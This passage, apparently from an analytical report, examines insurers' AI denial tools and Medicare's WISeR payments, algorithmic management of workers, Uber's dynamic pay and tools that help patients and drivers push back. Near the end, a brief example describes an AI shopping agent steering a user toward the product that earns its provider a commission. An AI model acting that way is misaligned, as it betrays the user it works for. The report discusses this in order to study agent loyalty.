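The complaint over nH Predict alleges that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. News reports often cite the 90% figure as the tool's error rate. If both figures are right, the 90% describes a tiny group of patients who had a reason to appeal and the means to do so. It is not an error rate for all denials, let alone for all of the tool's predictions.

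According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed decisions, at least partly. Out of 1,000 denials, that means 115 appeals and about 93 reversals. Assuming insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 98%, if every unappealed denial was wrong.

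It is hard to say where in this range the true error rate lies. Doctors probably appeal their strongest cases, which would make denials look worse than they are. But a frail patient may have a strong case and nobody to pursue it. A reversal also does not always mean that the insurer made a mistake, since KFF notes that the first request may have lacked documents that the appeal supplied. Finding the true rate would require independent doctors to review a random sample of denials, including ones that nobody appealed.

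High reversal rates are also common among insurers not involved in the lawsuit. In 2024 they ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene, and the average has been above 80% every year since 2019. These rates are a serious criticism of prior authorization as a whole, but they do not show that nH Predict makes more mistakes than human reviewers would.

### What a wrong denial costs the insurer

Appeals matter for another reason, which is that they determine how much an insurer can save by wrongly refusing care. Suppose the care costs C, a patient appeals with probability a, and the appeal succeeds with probability v. If handling an appeal costs the insurer k, its expected saving from a wrong denial is

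C(1 − a·v) − a·k

An insurer that denies a $10,000 nursing-home stay saves about $9,000 on average. This estimate uses KFF's average rates, with 11.5% of denials appealed and 80.7% of those appeals successful, and assumes that each appeal costs the insurer $500. If every patient appealed, the average saving would fall to about $1,400. The saving from wrong denials is probably below $9,000, because patients are likely to appeal them more often than correct ones and to win more often. If patients appealed 40% of wrong denials and won every appeal, the insurer would still save an average of $5,800 per denial.

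A successful appeal normally makes the insurer pay only what it already owed, and nothing for the patient's weeks of pain or lost mobility. In the terms of the call-centre example, appeals alone do little to raise the buyer's share of the harm. Software that makes denials cheaper can therefore increase the insurer's profit even if every patient who appeals gets a fair hearing. Tools that help patients write appeals would raise a, and perhaps v.

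Other costs do discourage wrong denials. If a woman goes home too early and falls, her Medicare Advantage insurer will usually have to pay for the new hospital stay. An insurer that expected this often would have a financial reason to approve her rehabilitation. Members can also change plans, and hospitals can stop accepting an insurer that refuses too many requests. These pressures are weaker when the harm appears slowly, or when the patient's family pays for the care the insurer refused.

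### Paying vendors for denials

In January 2026 the US government began using similar methods in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required advance approval. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The buyer is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. It assigned one company to each state and encouraged the companies to use AI. The targeted services include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds.

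Doctors can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays it. For a denied request, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the company's payment as

payment = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

B is the average amount Medicare pays for such a treatment in the area, including related services on the same day. The discount d removes savings that the new company did not produce. It is the share of claims that Medicare's existing contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier q is 1, 0.95 or 0.9, depending on the company's scores on measures such as accuracy and timeliness.

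If B is $1,000 and d is 4%, a company with the top quality score earns $240 for a denial that stands and nothing for an approval. With the lowest score, it would earn $216 per denial, so a company that could increase the number of denials that stand by more than 11% would make more money even after the full quality penalty. CMS can also withhold payments or end a company's contract, which may be a stronger deterrent than the quality penalty.

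The rules also require a clinician to review every denial, and they let doctors resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with a reviewer who has relevant expertise. The company loses its payment if a resubmission within 120 days succeeds or if Medicare later pays after an appeal. It cannot collect more than once for refusing the same request, and it must pay for each new review. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that this gives companies a reason to decide correctly the first time.

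That argument depends on doctors contesting bad decisions. If each successful resubmission costs the company $50 in staff time as well as the lost $240, denying a doubtful request is still profitable as long as fewer than about 83% of such denials are reversed. A busy clinic may not resubmit that often. The incentive would be weaker if CMS paid a flat fee for each review. Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS already pays its regular claims contractors for the cost of reviews rather than a share of savings.

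CMS and the companies are also exempting doctors from review if they have made at least ten requests and had at least 90% approved. This rewards careful doctors and removes pointless reviews. It also gives the companies fewer chances to earn money from denials, although CMS limits how strict the companies can make the exemption.

### The case for WISeR and its first results

The agency argues that refusing treatment can protect patients as well as save money. In announcing the programme, CMS (2025) cited an estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit. An unnecessary back injection puts the patient at risk, and she often pays part of the bill. Spending on skin substitutes also varies between states more than differences in medical need would easily explain. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* reports spending of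 $143 per person in Ohio and $674 in Oklahoma.

In 2014, Medicare began testing prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips. According to KFF, the test saved about $650 million over four years, and Medicare extended it nationwide because it met the requirements for saving money without reducing access or quality. This is good evidence that advance review can cut waste, but the program did not test review by companies that earn more by refusing care.

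Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of WISeR in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country during the two years before the launch and the six months after. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that injections fell 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services fell about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which suggests that the programme caused the drop.

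Part of the relative fall in injections came from growth in other states. The raw figures in Levin-Scherz (2026), *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, show a 7% decline in the WISeR states and a 14% increase elsewhere. The effect on injections also shrank from about 21% in the first three months to 9% in the next three, while the effect on the other services went from 21% to 18%. The effect may have weakened because companies fixed early delays or because doctors learned what to write in a request.

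Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. Their study also compares prior authorization with almost none, so it cannot show whether AI or paying for denials made the reviews stricter. A future study could test this by using human reviewers in some states and AI in others, and by varying whether the companies receive a flat fee or a share of the savings.

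The launch went badly in several states, according to government records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). In February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three days. Zyter had sent no decision letters in Arizona. In Washington, CMS questioned Virtix Health's pattern of denials and its incomplete letters.

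Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed technical problems and a rushed start, and said its clinical reviews had not suffered. The letters do not show how many patients went without care they needed, though a delay can hurt a patient even when the company eventually approves her request. Hanson describes an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to receive within about two weeks.

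The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in May that WISeR effectively transfers authority over some payment decisions to the companies. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the programme, but Congress instead passed a temporary budget law that leaves it running. That law expires on December 11, 2026.

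### Hospitals' software on the other side

Hospitals and doctors have the opposite financial interest from insurers. They usually earn more when insurers approve more treatment, or when their records support a higher bill. They buy AI tools that listen to appointments and draft notes, suggest billing codes, and write replies to insurers. Some of these tools run on language models. A doctor who types less has more time for patients, and better notes may get a patient a treatment that the insurer would otherwise refuse.

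The same notes can also make her care more expensive. Suppose a clinic receives $90 for a simple visit and $130 for a complex one. If the software finds a second condition that the doctor treated but forgot to record, the higher bill is correct. If it prompts the doctor to mention conditions that did not affect the visit, the extra $40 pays for no additional care. A patient who owes 20% of the bill pays $8 of that herself, and she may never notice because the visit was the same.

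Medicare Advantage insurers can benefit from longer patient records because Medicare pays them more for members with more serious diagnoses. An insurer can therefore profit both from software that finds additional illnesses in a patient's file and from separate software used to deny payment for treating them.

When hospitals and insurers both buy such tools, the effects may largely cancel out. Suppose a hospital spends $1 million on software that adds $3 million to its bills, and an insurer spends $1 million on software that rejects $3 million of them. Each ends up $1 million worse off than if neither had bought anything. But a hospital that gave up its software alone would lose $3 million in revenue to save $1 million, and the insurer faces the same choice. Patients are likely to bear some of the combined $2 million cost through premiums and taxes, though neither buyer has to consult them.

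These numbers are invented, but hospitals in the Washington survey did report adding staff to handle WISeR's paperwork. If each of the 53 million Medicare Advantage requests in 2024 cost the doctor's office and the insurer only $10 each in administrative work, the total would exceed $1 billion for the year. AI could reduce the cost per request, but the lower cost could also lead both sides to produce more requests, denials and appeals. The early WISeR results are consistent with doctors adapting to the reviewer, though they do not show that doctors used AI to do so.

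### Laws requiring a clinician's decision

Several states have responded by requiring a person to make the final decision. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to decide whether to deny care as medically unnecessary. In September 2025, Texas began barring insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such a denial, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually. All three states still let insurers use software for other work, and none gives patients a say in which product their insurer buys.

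State laws also leave out many patients, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage or the health plans of employers that pay claims themselves. Medicare requires Medicare Advantage plans to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and to have an appropriate health professional review denials based on medical necessity. In 2024 CMS told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help make a coverage decision but must base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances. For example, a predicted discharge date alone would not be enough to end payment for a nursing-home stay.

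A legal duty to involve a clinician helps only if she is free to disagree with the software. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and colleagues, 2026) calls for more transparency about how AI tools approve or deny claims. Useful records would include how long each reviewer spent on a case, how often she overruled the software and whether her employer penalised her for doing so. A regulator could use them to distinguish a doctor who read the file and agreed with the software from a doctor who had 1.2 seconds to decide and a target to meet.

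## Management software bought by employers and platforms

An insurer's doctor who has a target to meet is also an employee, and her employer may use software to count her cases and time her decisions. Employers buy such software to do part of a manager's work, such as setting shifts and rating performance. Researchers call this algorithmic management. Platforms such as Uber build their own software, so they are both buyer and vendor. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* that most of these tools are not AI.

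### The management loop

*Artificial intelligence for worker management*, a report by the EU's workplace-safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes systems that collect data on workers, often in real time, and feed it to a model that makes decisions or advises a manager. Those decisions change how people work, which changes the data the system collects next.

Suppose a warehouse buys management software for its pickers, who collect items from shelves. Each picker's scanner logs when they collect each item. The software converts the log into a score, such as 95 items an hour, and forecasts how many pickers the warehouse will need for tomorrow's orders. It then sets a target and assigns everyone a shift and a route. Pickers may earn a bonus for beating the target and get a warning for missing it. They adjust their pace in response, and the scanners log the change.

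Employers build their goals into the software mainly through the score and the target. Managers choose items per hour as the measure, and decide how to calculate the target and what happens to someone who misses it. A harmless-looking rule can have harsh results. Suppose five pickers collect 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 items an hour, and the software sets each month's target at the previous month's average. The first target is 100. The two slowest pickers speed up to meet it, which raises the average to 106, so three pickers have to speed up the following month. If everyone manages to keep up, the target climbs towards 120, the pace of the fastest picker, although no manager decided that everybody should work that fast. The employer could avoid this by fixing the target at a pace that a safety specialist thinks people can sustain, but it would give up some output.

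A picker's scanner doesn't record her sore shoulder or skipped toilet break, and it registers the ten minutes she spends helping a new colleague only as a fall in her own score. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) describe a newer problem. Employers may raise targets because AI supposedly makes people faster, while the workers spend much of their time checking and correcting its output. The scholars also note that a system can comply with data-protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets, because those rules govern personal data and not the pace of work.

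Some of these harms eventually affect the employer through sick leave and resignations. But those come months later, and perhaps nobody will connect them to the target.

### How many workplaces use it

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The survey covered 15 tools for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers, such as software that allocates shifts, tracks location or ranks performance. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of these tools.

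The widest gap between countries is in discipline. Stan reports that 67% of US firms use software to sanction workers, compared with 4% in Europe, and attributes the difference to the law. That explanation is plausible, but the survey can't establish it. The OECD also lists the attitudes of firms and workers, and negotiation between them, as possible reasons.

An October 2026 Eurobarometer, one of the EU's regular opinion polls, surveyed small and mid-sized companies. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% already use AI or algorithmic management, and that 90% say people take the decisions. The most common use is customer service, which has little to do with managing staff. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 36% of the companies with such tools use them to monitor performance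 and 30% for planning and staff scheduling, which would be only about 15% and 13% of all the companies surveyed.

Researchers have also surveyed workers. Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,273 Americans for a think tank in July 2024 and first published the results in Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024). Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) lists the results by type of monitoring: 52% of workers reported monitoring of their work devices, 45% cameras, 37% productivity tracking and 27% location tracking. For Europe, Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, in which employees answered questions about computer programs that do three tasks.

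| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Managers | The firm has at least one of 15 tools | 90% in the US, 79% on average in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, 40% in Japan |
| Eurobarometer | Small and mid-sized EU companies | The company uses AI or algorithmic management for any purpose | 42% |
| Equitable Growth | US workers | At least one form of electronic monitoring | 69% (68% in the 2024 report) |
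| Equitable Growth | US workers | An automated tool sets schedules or tasks | 40% |
| Eurofound | EU employees | A program monitors performance, allocates tasks or sets working hours | 19%, 18% and 10% respectively |

The OECD counts firms, so a firm with 1,000 employees that tracks only its 50 drivers counts in full, even though just 5% of its staff would report any tracking. The OECD also includes software that only collects data about workers, and a camera in a shop is enough to put an American worker in the 69%. The table therefore does not show that 90% of American workers are managed by algorithms, or that European use fell from 79% to 42%.

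Employer size also matters. In the American survey, 88% of people at organisations with 1,000 or more workers reported monitoring, compared with 43% at those with fewer than ten. The Eurobarometer left out the largest companies. Workers may also be unaware of software that runs in the background, or wrongly assume it is there.

Surveys that ask about the same thing get similar answers. The American Job Quality Survey, with over 18,000 respondents, found that about 42% of US employees had at least a little electronic monitoring of their performance, close to the 37% in Hertel-Fernandez's survey who reported productivity tracking. Estimates differ more when surveys use different definitions. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, cites European figures ranging from 14.5% of firms to 51.3% in an earlier Eurobarometer. EU-OSHA's figure is 78% of the workers it interviewed, because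 it counts anyone whose pace of work, tasks or monitoring involves a digital tool.

The narrower figures are more useful for judging who is harmed, since a program that sets someone's hours can hurt her in ways that a login record usually cannot. In the American survey, 52% of Black workers and 46% of Hispanic workers said a computer system set their schedules at least some of the time, compared with 30% of White workers. Hertel-Fernandez attributes such gaps to the occupations and industries in which people work.

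### Work pace, anxiety and injury

Hertel-Fernandez also asked the 1,273 workers about their health. Those who reported constant productivity monitoring were worse off on every measure than those who reported none.

| Reported by workers | Productivity monitored "all the time" | Never monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Working faster than is healthy or safe | 46% | 15% |
| Anxious at work all or some of the time | 53% | 41% |
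| Injured at work in the past year | About 9% | About 4% |
| Injury that needed medical attention | 7% | 2% |

The differences remained after adjustment for worker and workplace characteristics. The gap in work pace is the most convincing because it is large and a target affects pace directly. The injury figures involve few people. Since 37% of the sample reported any regular productivity monitoring, the 9% injury figure for those with constant monitoring represents at most about 40 people.

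A survey taken at one moment cannot show that the monitoring came first. Employers may install more of it where the work was already fast and dangerous, or watch people more closely after an accident. An anxious worker may also be more likely to notice a camera. The question has been hard to settle at Amazon's warehouses, where The Washington Post found higher injury rates than at other warehousing companies. Washington state's labour inspectors cited Amazon after concluding that practices including productivity tracking forced people to work at unsafe speeds, but a judge later cleared the company of those citations.

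Eurofound's larger survey has the same difficulty. It measures "job strain", which occurs when a job's demands exceed resources such as autonomy and support. Employees under algorithmic management generally reported more strain. Strain was most closely linked to automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and least closely to automated task allocation.

Among people already in strained jobs, Eurofound found that monitoring was associated with slightly more exhaustion and work-family conflict than the strain alone would predict. Automated scheduling slightly reduced the ill effects of strain, though this result was of borderline statistical significance, and task allocation made no difference. Valerus's experience of automated scheduling was much worse, so its effect probably depends a good deal on the goals the buyer sets for the software.

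A company that installed monitoring in some warehouses a year before others would provide a better test. If work pace and injuries rose earlier in the warehouses that got the software first, the software would be the likely cause. Calder-Wang and Kim could make roughly this comparison for apartment buildings because rents are in commercial databases, but data on injuries and work pace are mostly in employers' own files.

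Managers are happier with the results. In the OECD survey, 60% said the tools improved their decisions, mainly by giving them more information, speed and freedom to decide. But nearly two-thirds of those using the tools had at least one concern. The most common, mentioned by 28%, was unclear accountability for wrong decisions, and 27% thought the tools protected workers' health inadequately. Managers can hold both views, because a decision can be better for the firm and still wear out the worker it concerns. These are managers' opinions, which the OECD did not check against output or sick leave.

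### What the monitoring is for

The same American survey contains the best evidence that monitoring need not harm workers. Hertel-Fernandez found no link between worse health and monitoring that workers believed was there to protect their safety or improve their performance. Monitoring that they thought was meant to discipline them or discourage them from discussing problems had a much stronger link to harm. Some of this difference may arise because unhappy workers assume the worst about their employers' motives. Still, the pattern fits the idea that the buyer's purpose matters more than the device.

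If a camera in a lorry cab wakes a driver who is nodding off, it benefits him, his employer and everyone else on the road. The employer could also use the same footage to dismiss him for glancing at his phone. *How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience* (2025), from the US technology think tank ITIF, says that a federal report buried such benefits, although four commenters, including a union, had said that employers use surveillance tools to prevent or reduce illness. Those comments show that some workers' representatives see a benefit, but a measured fall in crashes or illness would be stronger evidence.

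Software could also assign work more fairly than a supervisor who has favourites. American managers in the OECD survey commonly believed that the tools made decisions less biased, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase in bias. If they are all using the same software, some of them must be wrong, but they may be using different products, and American firms use far more of these tools.

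Workers' influence over the software seems to matter too. According to FEPS, a centre-left European think tank, Norwegian employees under algorithmic management reported less autonomy, heavier workloads and more stress, but the size of these effects depended on workplace conditions. EU-OSHA's *Digital technologies for worker management* compared two car-industry firms, in Belgium and Italy, and also concluded that the managers' approach shaped the effect on workers. That supports Aramayo's claim to the Senate that such outcomes are management decisions, though two firms are a small sample.

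*New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement by TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD, cites Nordic evidence that the harms are milder where workers have substantial influence. TUAC has an interest in that conclusion, and employers who share decisions may be better employers in other ways. But Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms that points in the same direction. Such influence may be rarer than firms' claims suggest, since TUAC notes that 63% of firms claim to consult workers, but that they mostly consult managers.

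### Uber drivers before and after dynamic pricing

Pay is easier to measure than strain because platforms record every trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 1.5 million trips that 258 British Uber drivers made between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had obtained their records under data-protection law.

Uber used to calculate a fare from time and distance and keep a fixed commission, at first 20% and later 25%, so when a passenger paid more, the driver earned more. In February 2023 it began introducing "dynamic pricing", first in London. Software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the location, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Uber also stopped showing drivers what the passenger had paid, and it bars them from asking.

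A driver's hourly earnings depend on which hours count. Uber counts the time from setting off for a pickup to the end of the trip. An employment tribunal also counted time spent logged in and waiting for a request, and the UK Supreme Court upheld its view in 2021.

| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
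| Leaving out waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Drivers pay for fuel, insurance and repairs out of these sums. They spent roughly 60% of their logged-in time on trips and pickups before the change and 53% after it, estimated by dividing the first row by the second. Most of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits, and only a small part from lower pay for the driving itself.

This makes it harder to blame the pricing software. Waits could have grown because Uber signed up more drivers, as drivers in the study's workshops suspected. Either way, drivers bear the loss. Uber pays nothing for waiting time, so an extra car shortens passengers' waits at almost no expense to the company. In the terms of the call-centre example, Uber's share of this loss is close to zero.

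Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more, so new drivers do not explain the fall in hourly earnings.

Uber's share of the fares is the most disputed part. After press reports that it kept as much as 47% of some fares, a spokesman said this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the rate had been stable for years. Binns and colleagues partly confirm the spokesman's account. Averaged over trips, Uber's cut was still 25%, but the median cut was 29%. Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger had paid on others.

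A stable average can also hide a transfer from drivers to Uber, because the company took a larger percentage of the more expensive fares. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare. Its average cut is 25%, but it collects £13 of the £40, where a flat 25% would have brought in £10. In general,

Uber's share of all fares = t̄ + Cov(t, f) / f̄

where t is the fraction Uber keeps of a trip, f is the fare, a bar marks an average over trips, and the covariance Cov(t, f) is positive when Uber keeps a larger fraction of higher fares. Under a fixed commission it was zero. Uber's own weekly figures also come out lower than the study's because it first subtracts passengers' discounts and costs such as London's congestion charge.

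Binns and colleagues estimate that Uber's revenue from each hour a driver spent on trips, after paying the driver, rose 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 after Uber introduced dynamic pricing. This is probably the weakest of their main results, because the earlier period includes the pandemic and Uber's records for the year just before the change lacked passengers' fares. They also don't say whether they adjusted the two figures for inflation, which was high between the two periods, so the real increase may be much smaller.

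The study has no comparison group, and Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting times. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed over the same period. Uber introduced the system in London before other cities, which might have allowed a comparison, but it never announced the later dates. Most of the drivers in the sample also work in London. The 258 drivers, out of about 100,000 in Britain, volunteered through a group that campaigns for gig workers, so people with grievances may be over-represented. The records clearly show that Uber changed how it splits fares, but the claim that the software cut drivers' hourly income is plausible and unproven.

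Drivers in the workshops did not object to forecasting itself. One suggested that Uber advise people which hours to work, and another agreed, complaining that the company invests heavily in AI but not in tools for drivers. Binns and colleagues agree that demand is predictable enough for a service to offer drivers set hours and reduce their waiting time. Uber has the data to do this, but it would be spending money to reduce waiting time that it doesn't pay for.

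### Different pay for the same work

A more serious charge is that platforms pay each driver as little as that driver will accept. The legal scholar Veena Dubal calls this "algorithmic wage discrimination," in which a company uses data about its workers to pay them different hourly amounts for broadly similar work. Pay need not differ by race or sex for the term to apply, though such differences could result. Dubal has also compared this work to gambling, because workers cannot predict what they will earn in the next hour.

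Suppose one driver needs money for rent and has accepted every £10 trip offered for a month, while another regularly refuses anything below £13. A platform that has to post a single rate must pay both of them £13 if it wants both on the road. If it can tailor its offers, it pays the first driver £10 and keeps the other £3, so the drivers with the fewest alternatives would lose the most.

In a call with investors in February 2024, Uber's chief executive described the company's aim as offering "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on drivers' preferences and behaviour. This gives critics some reason for suspicion, since it could mean paying compliant drivers less. But it could also mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them, which would benefit everyone involved.

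The British records do not settle whether Uber treats drivers unequally. Binns and colleagues grouped drivers by whether their hourly pay rose or fell after dynamic pricing began. The two groups had earned similar amounts before then, but grouping them this way guaranteed that their pay would diverge, so the divergence alone does not show unequal treatment. Drivers whose pay held up also accepted a slightly larger share of offers. That fits poorly with the idea that Uber punishes people who accept everything, unless those drivers accepted more because their offers were better.

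Binns and colleagues also trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables, including distance, duration and time of day. A model trained on 2022 trips failed completely on 2023 trips, so what drivers had learned about which trips paid well was suddenly of little use. But a model trained on 2023 trips explained 89% of the variation in pay in 2024. Pay under the new system was therefore fairly predictable, which is some indirect evidence against large differences in pay between drivers on similar trips. The test could easily miss small differences. If Uber paid one driver 5% less for every trip, the loss would matter to him but would be tiny compared with the difference in pay between a short ride and a trip to the airport.

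To prove the charge, researchers would need to separate the trip from the person driving:

w = f(x) + g(d) + ε

Here w is the pay offered, x describes the trip and the state of the market at the time, d is the driver's record, and ε is chance. If pay depends only on the trip and the market, g(d) is the same for everyone. Under wage discrimination in Dubal's sense, g(d) would vary between drivers, and in the worst version it would fall for those who have accepted low offers before.

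The data would have to include the offers that drivers turned down. Otherwise, a driver who accepts only well-paid trips would look favoured even if everyone received identical offers. The cleanest evidence would be simultaneous offers of the same trip to different drivers at different rates. Failing that, researchers could ask a random half of a group of volunteer drivers to refuse low offers for a month, then compare what the platform offered each half for similar trips. Uber could answer the question sooner by disclosing which facts about a driver affect his pay. A driver cannot answer it alone because his app shows only his own offers.

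## Tools built for workers, tenants and patients

If enough drivers share their records, a driver can find out whether others get better offers. Non-profits and university researchers have built tools to collect these records, and other groups have built tools that rate employers or draft appeals. Companies and researchers are also testing AI agents that negotiate on a person's behalf.

### From drivers' records to courts and legislatures

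European data-protection law lets people demand the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, helps drivers and couriers make these requests and pools the results. Waag's *Worker Info Exchange* explains that the aim is to expose practices that no worker could see alone.

Getting the data can take years. Two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, wanted an explanation after Uber used an automated system to dismiss them. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for the drivers and held that trade secrets did not justify withholding the information, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber did not comply, and in October a court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*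 that the judge asked whether Uber was withholding the information for the sake of its business.

Other drivers made data requests, and the records they obtained led to the finding that British drivers' hourly pay fell after dynamic pricing began. Digital Watch's *Legal action targets Uber AI pay model* reports that Worker Info Exchange demanded that Uber stop setting pay this way. In September 2026, the organization went to court in Amsterdam. The claim covers drivers in seven countries, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, and British drivers put their loss at £5,300 a year. Uber categorically rejects the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

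The Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* puts the number of drivers at about 241,000 and reports that the Dutch data-protection authority had fined Uber €825 million a month earlier for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without adequate notice. Uber said it would appeal. The drivers' requests have led to penalties and a study, but not yet to a ruling on pay.

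Drivers in Colorado have helped change a law. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Dalal and Di (2025) describe a web app they built with a drivers' union to estimate a platform's "take rate", the percentage of each fare it keeps. The union needed an average over many trips because a platform can dismiss one driver's receipt as unusual.

Over 18 months, 45 drivers shared records of more than 76,000 trips. The union was campaigning for Senate Bill 24-75, which called for platforms to disclose more about how they operate. The bill passed, and organisers told the researchers that FairFare had influenced both its wording and its passage. They may overstate the tool's role because the campaign was their own. Disclosure also does not by itself raise drivers' pay.

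The sample also contains less information than its size suggests, because one driver's trips tend to resemble each other. The equivalent number of trips by unrelated drivers is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of trips, m is the number per driver, and ρ is the share of the variation in take rates that comes from differences between drivers. Here m is about 1,690. If ρ is only 5%, the 76,000 trips are worth about 890 trips by separate drivers. That is enough for a fair estimate of the average take rate, provided these drivers are typical. But 45 people are too few to show whether a platform treats some kinds of driver worse than others.

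### Ratings and appeal letters

Workers can also rate the companies that buy their work. In the late 2000s, researchers built Turkopticon, a browser add-on for people doing small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where companies could refuse to pay for finished work and still keep it. Workers reviewed the companies, and the add-on displayed the reviews beside new tasks so that workers could avoid companies that often refused payment. Ratings are easy to collect, but they help only workers who can choose between companies. They don't help an interpreter who has one employer and already knows that it cancels shifts at short notice.

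Appeal tools can help patients contest insurance denials. Counterforce Health, a North Carolina non-profit, offers a free one. It analyses the insurer's denial letter and the patient's policy, and searches medical journals and data from insurance reviews for supporting evidence, according to Axios' *RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials* (2025) and POZ's *AI vs. AI*. It then drafts an appeal. A case manager can edit the letter and help take the case to a state insurance commissioner, according to HealthWell Foundation (2026). The cancer charity Triage Cancer offers its own appeal tool, the *Triage Health Appeals Navigator*.

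The only success rates available are Counterforce's own. GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) gives a rate of over 50%, against 40% for appeals in general. *ABC News WTVD Spotlights Counterforce Health*, a blog post from Counterforce's sister company CareYaya, gives 70%. Neither figure comes from a comparison of similar patients. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse about 80% of the denials that patients appeal, so a different mix of patients could easily explain a ten-point gap. A better test would give the tool to a random half of the patients who ask for help.

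Persuading more people to appeal could matter more than writing better letters. In the earlier example of a $10,000 nursing-home stay, 11.5% of patients appeal and each appeal costs the insurer $500. Raising the success rate from 40% to 50% would cut the insurer's expected saving from a wrong denial by $115. Keeping the success rate at 40% but doubling the share of patients who appeal would cut that saving by about $518.

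Tenants have similar tools for some disputes. In New York, the non-profit JustFix has helped them send landlords formal demands for repairs. Rents recommended by software are harder to contest because most private landlords have no appeals procedure and no duty to justify the price.

### Agents with no duty to a platform

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* proposes software that would act for people as well as write for them. An "agent advocate" would represent only its user and have no obligations to any platform. It could browse a shopping site and leave out the advertisements, combine several social media feeds, or help organise a joint complaint.

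The proposal depends on public access to computing power and capable open models, because a company that rents its model to an advocate could later withdraw it. Agents would also need credentials that identify who is responsible for them, and clearing houses that guard against fraud and handle complaints. A user could tell her agent to deal only with agents of similar ability. Regulators would have to stop platforms from blocking these agents.

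These tools face serious obstacles. Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will act in its user's interests, and a firm that begins by serving users may later find that serving advertisers pays better. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed because people stayed where their friends and sellers already were. An agent that can use any website might make leaving a platform easier, since its user could stay in touch with the people still on it.

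Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, wants to test agents' loyalty too. Its *Building Consumer Agency* distinguishes agents that work for a person from agents that work on her. *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, its account of a 2025 workshop at Stanford, gives the example of a user who asks an agent for the best dishwasher and may get the one that earns the agent's provider the highest commission.

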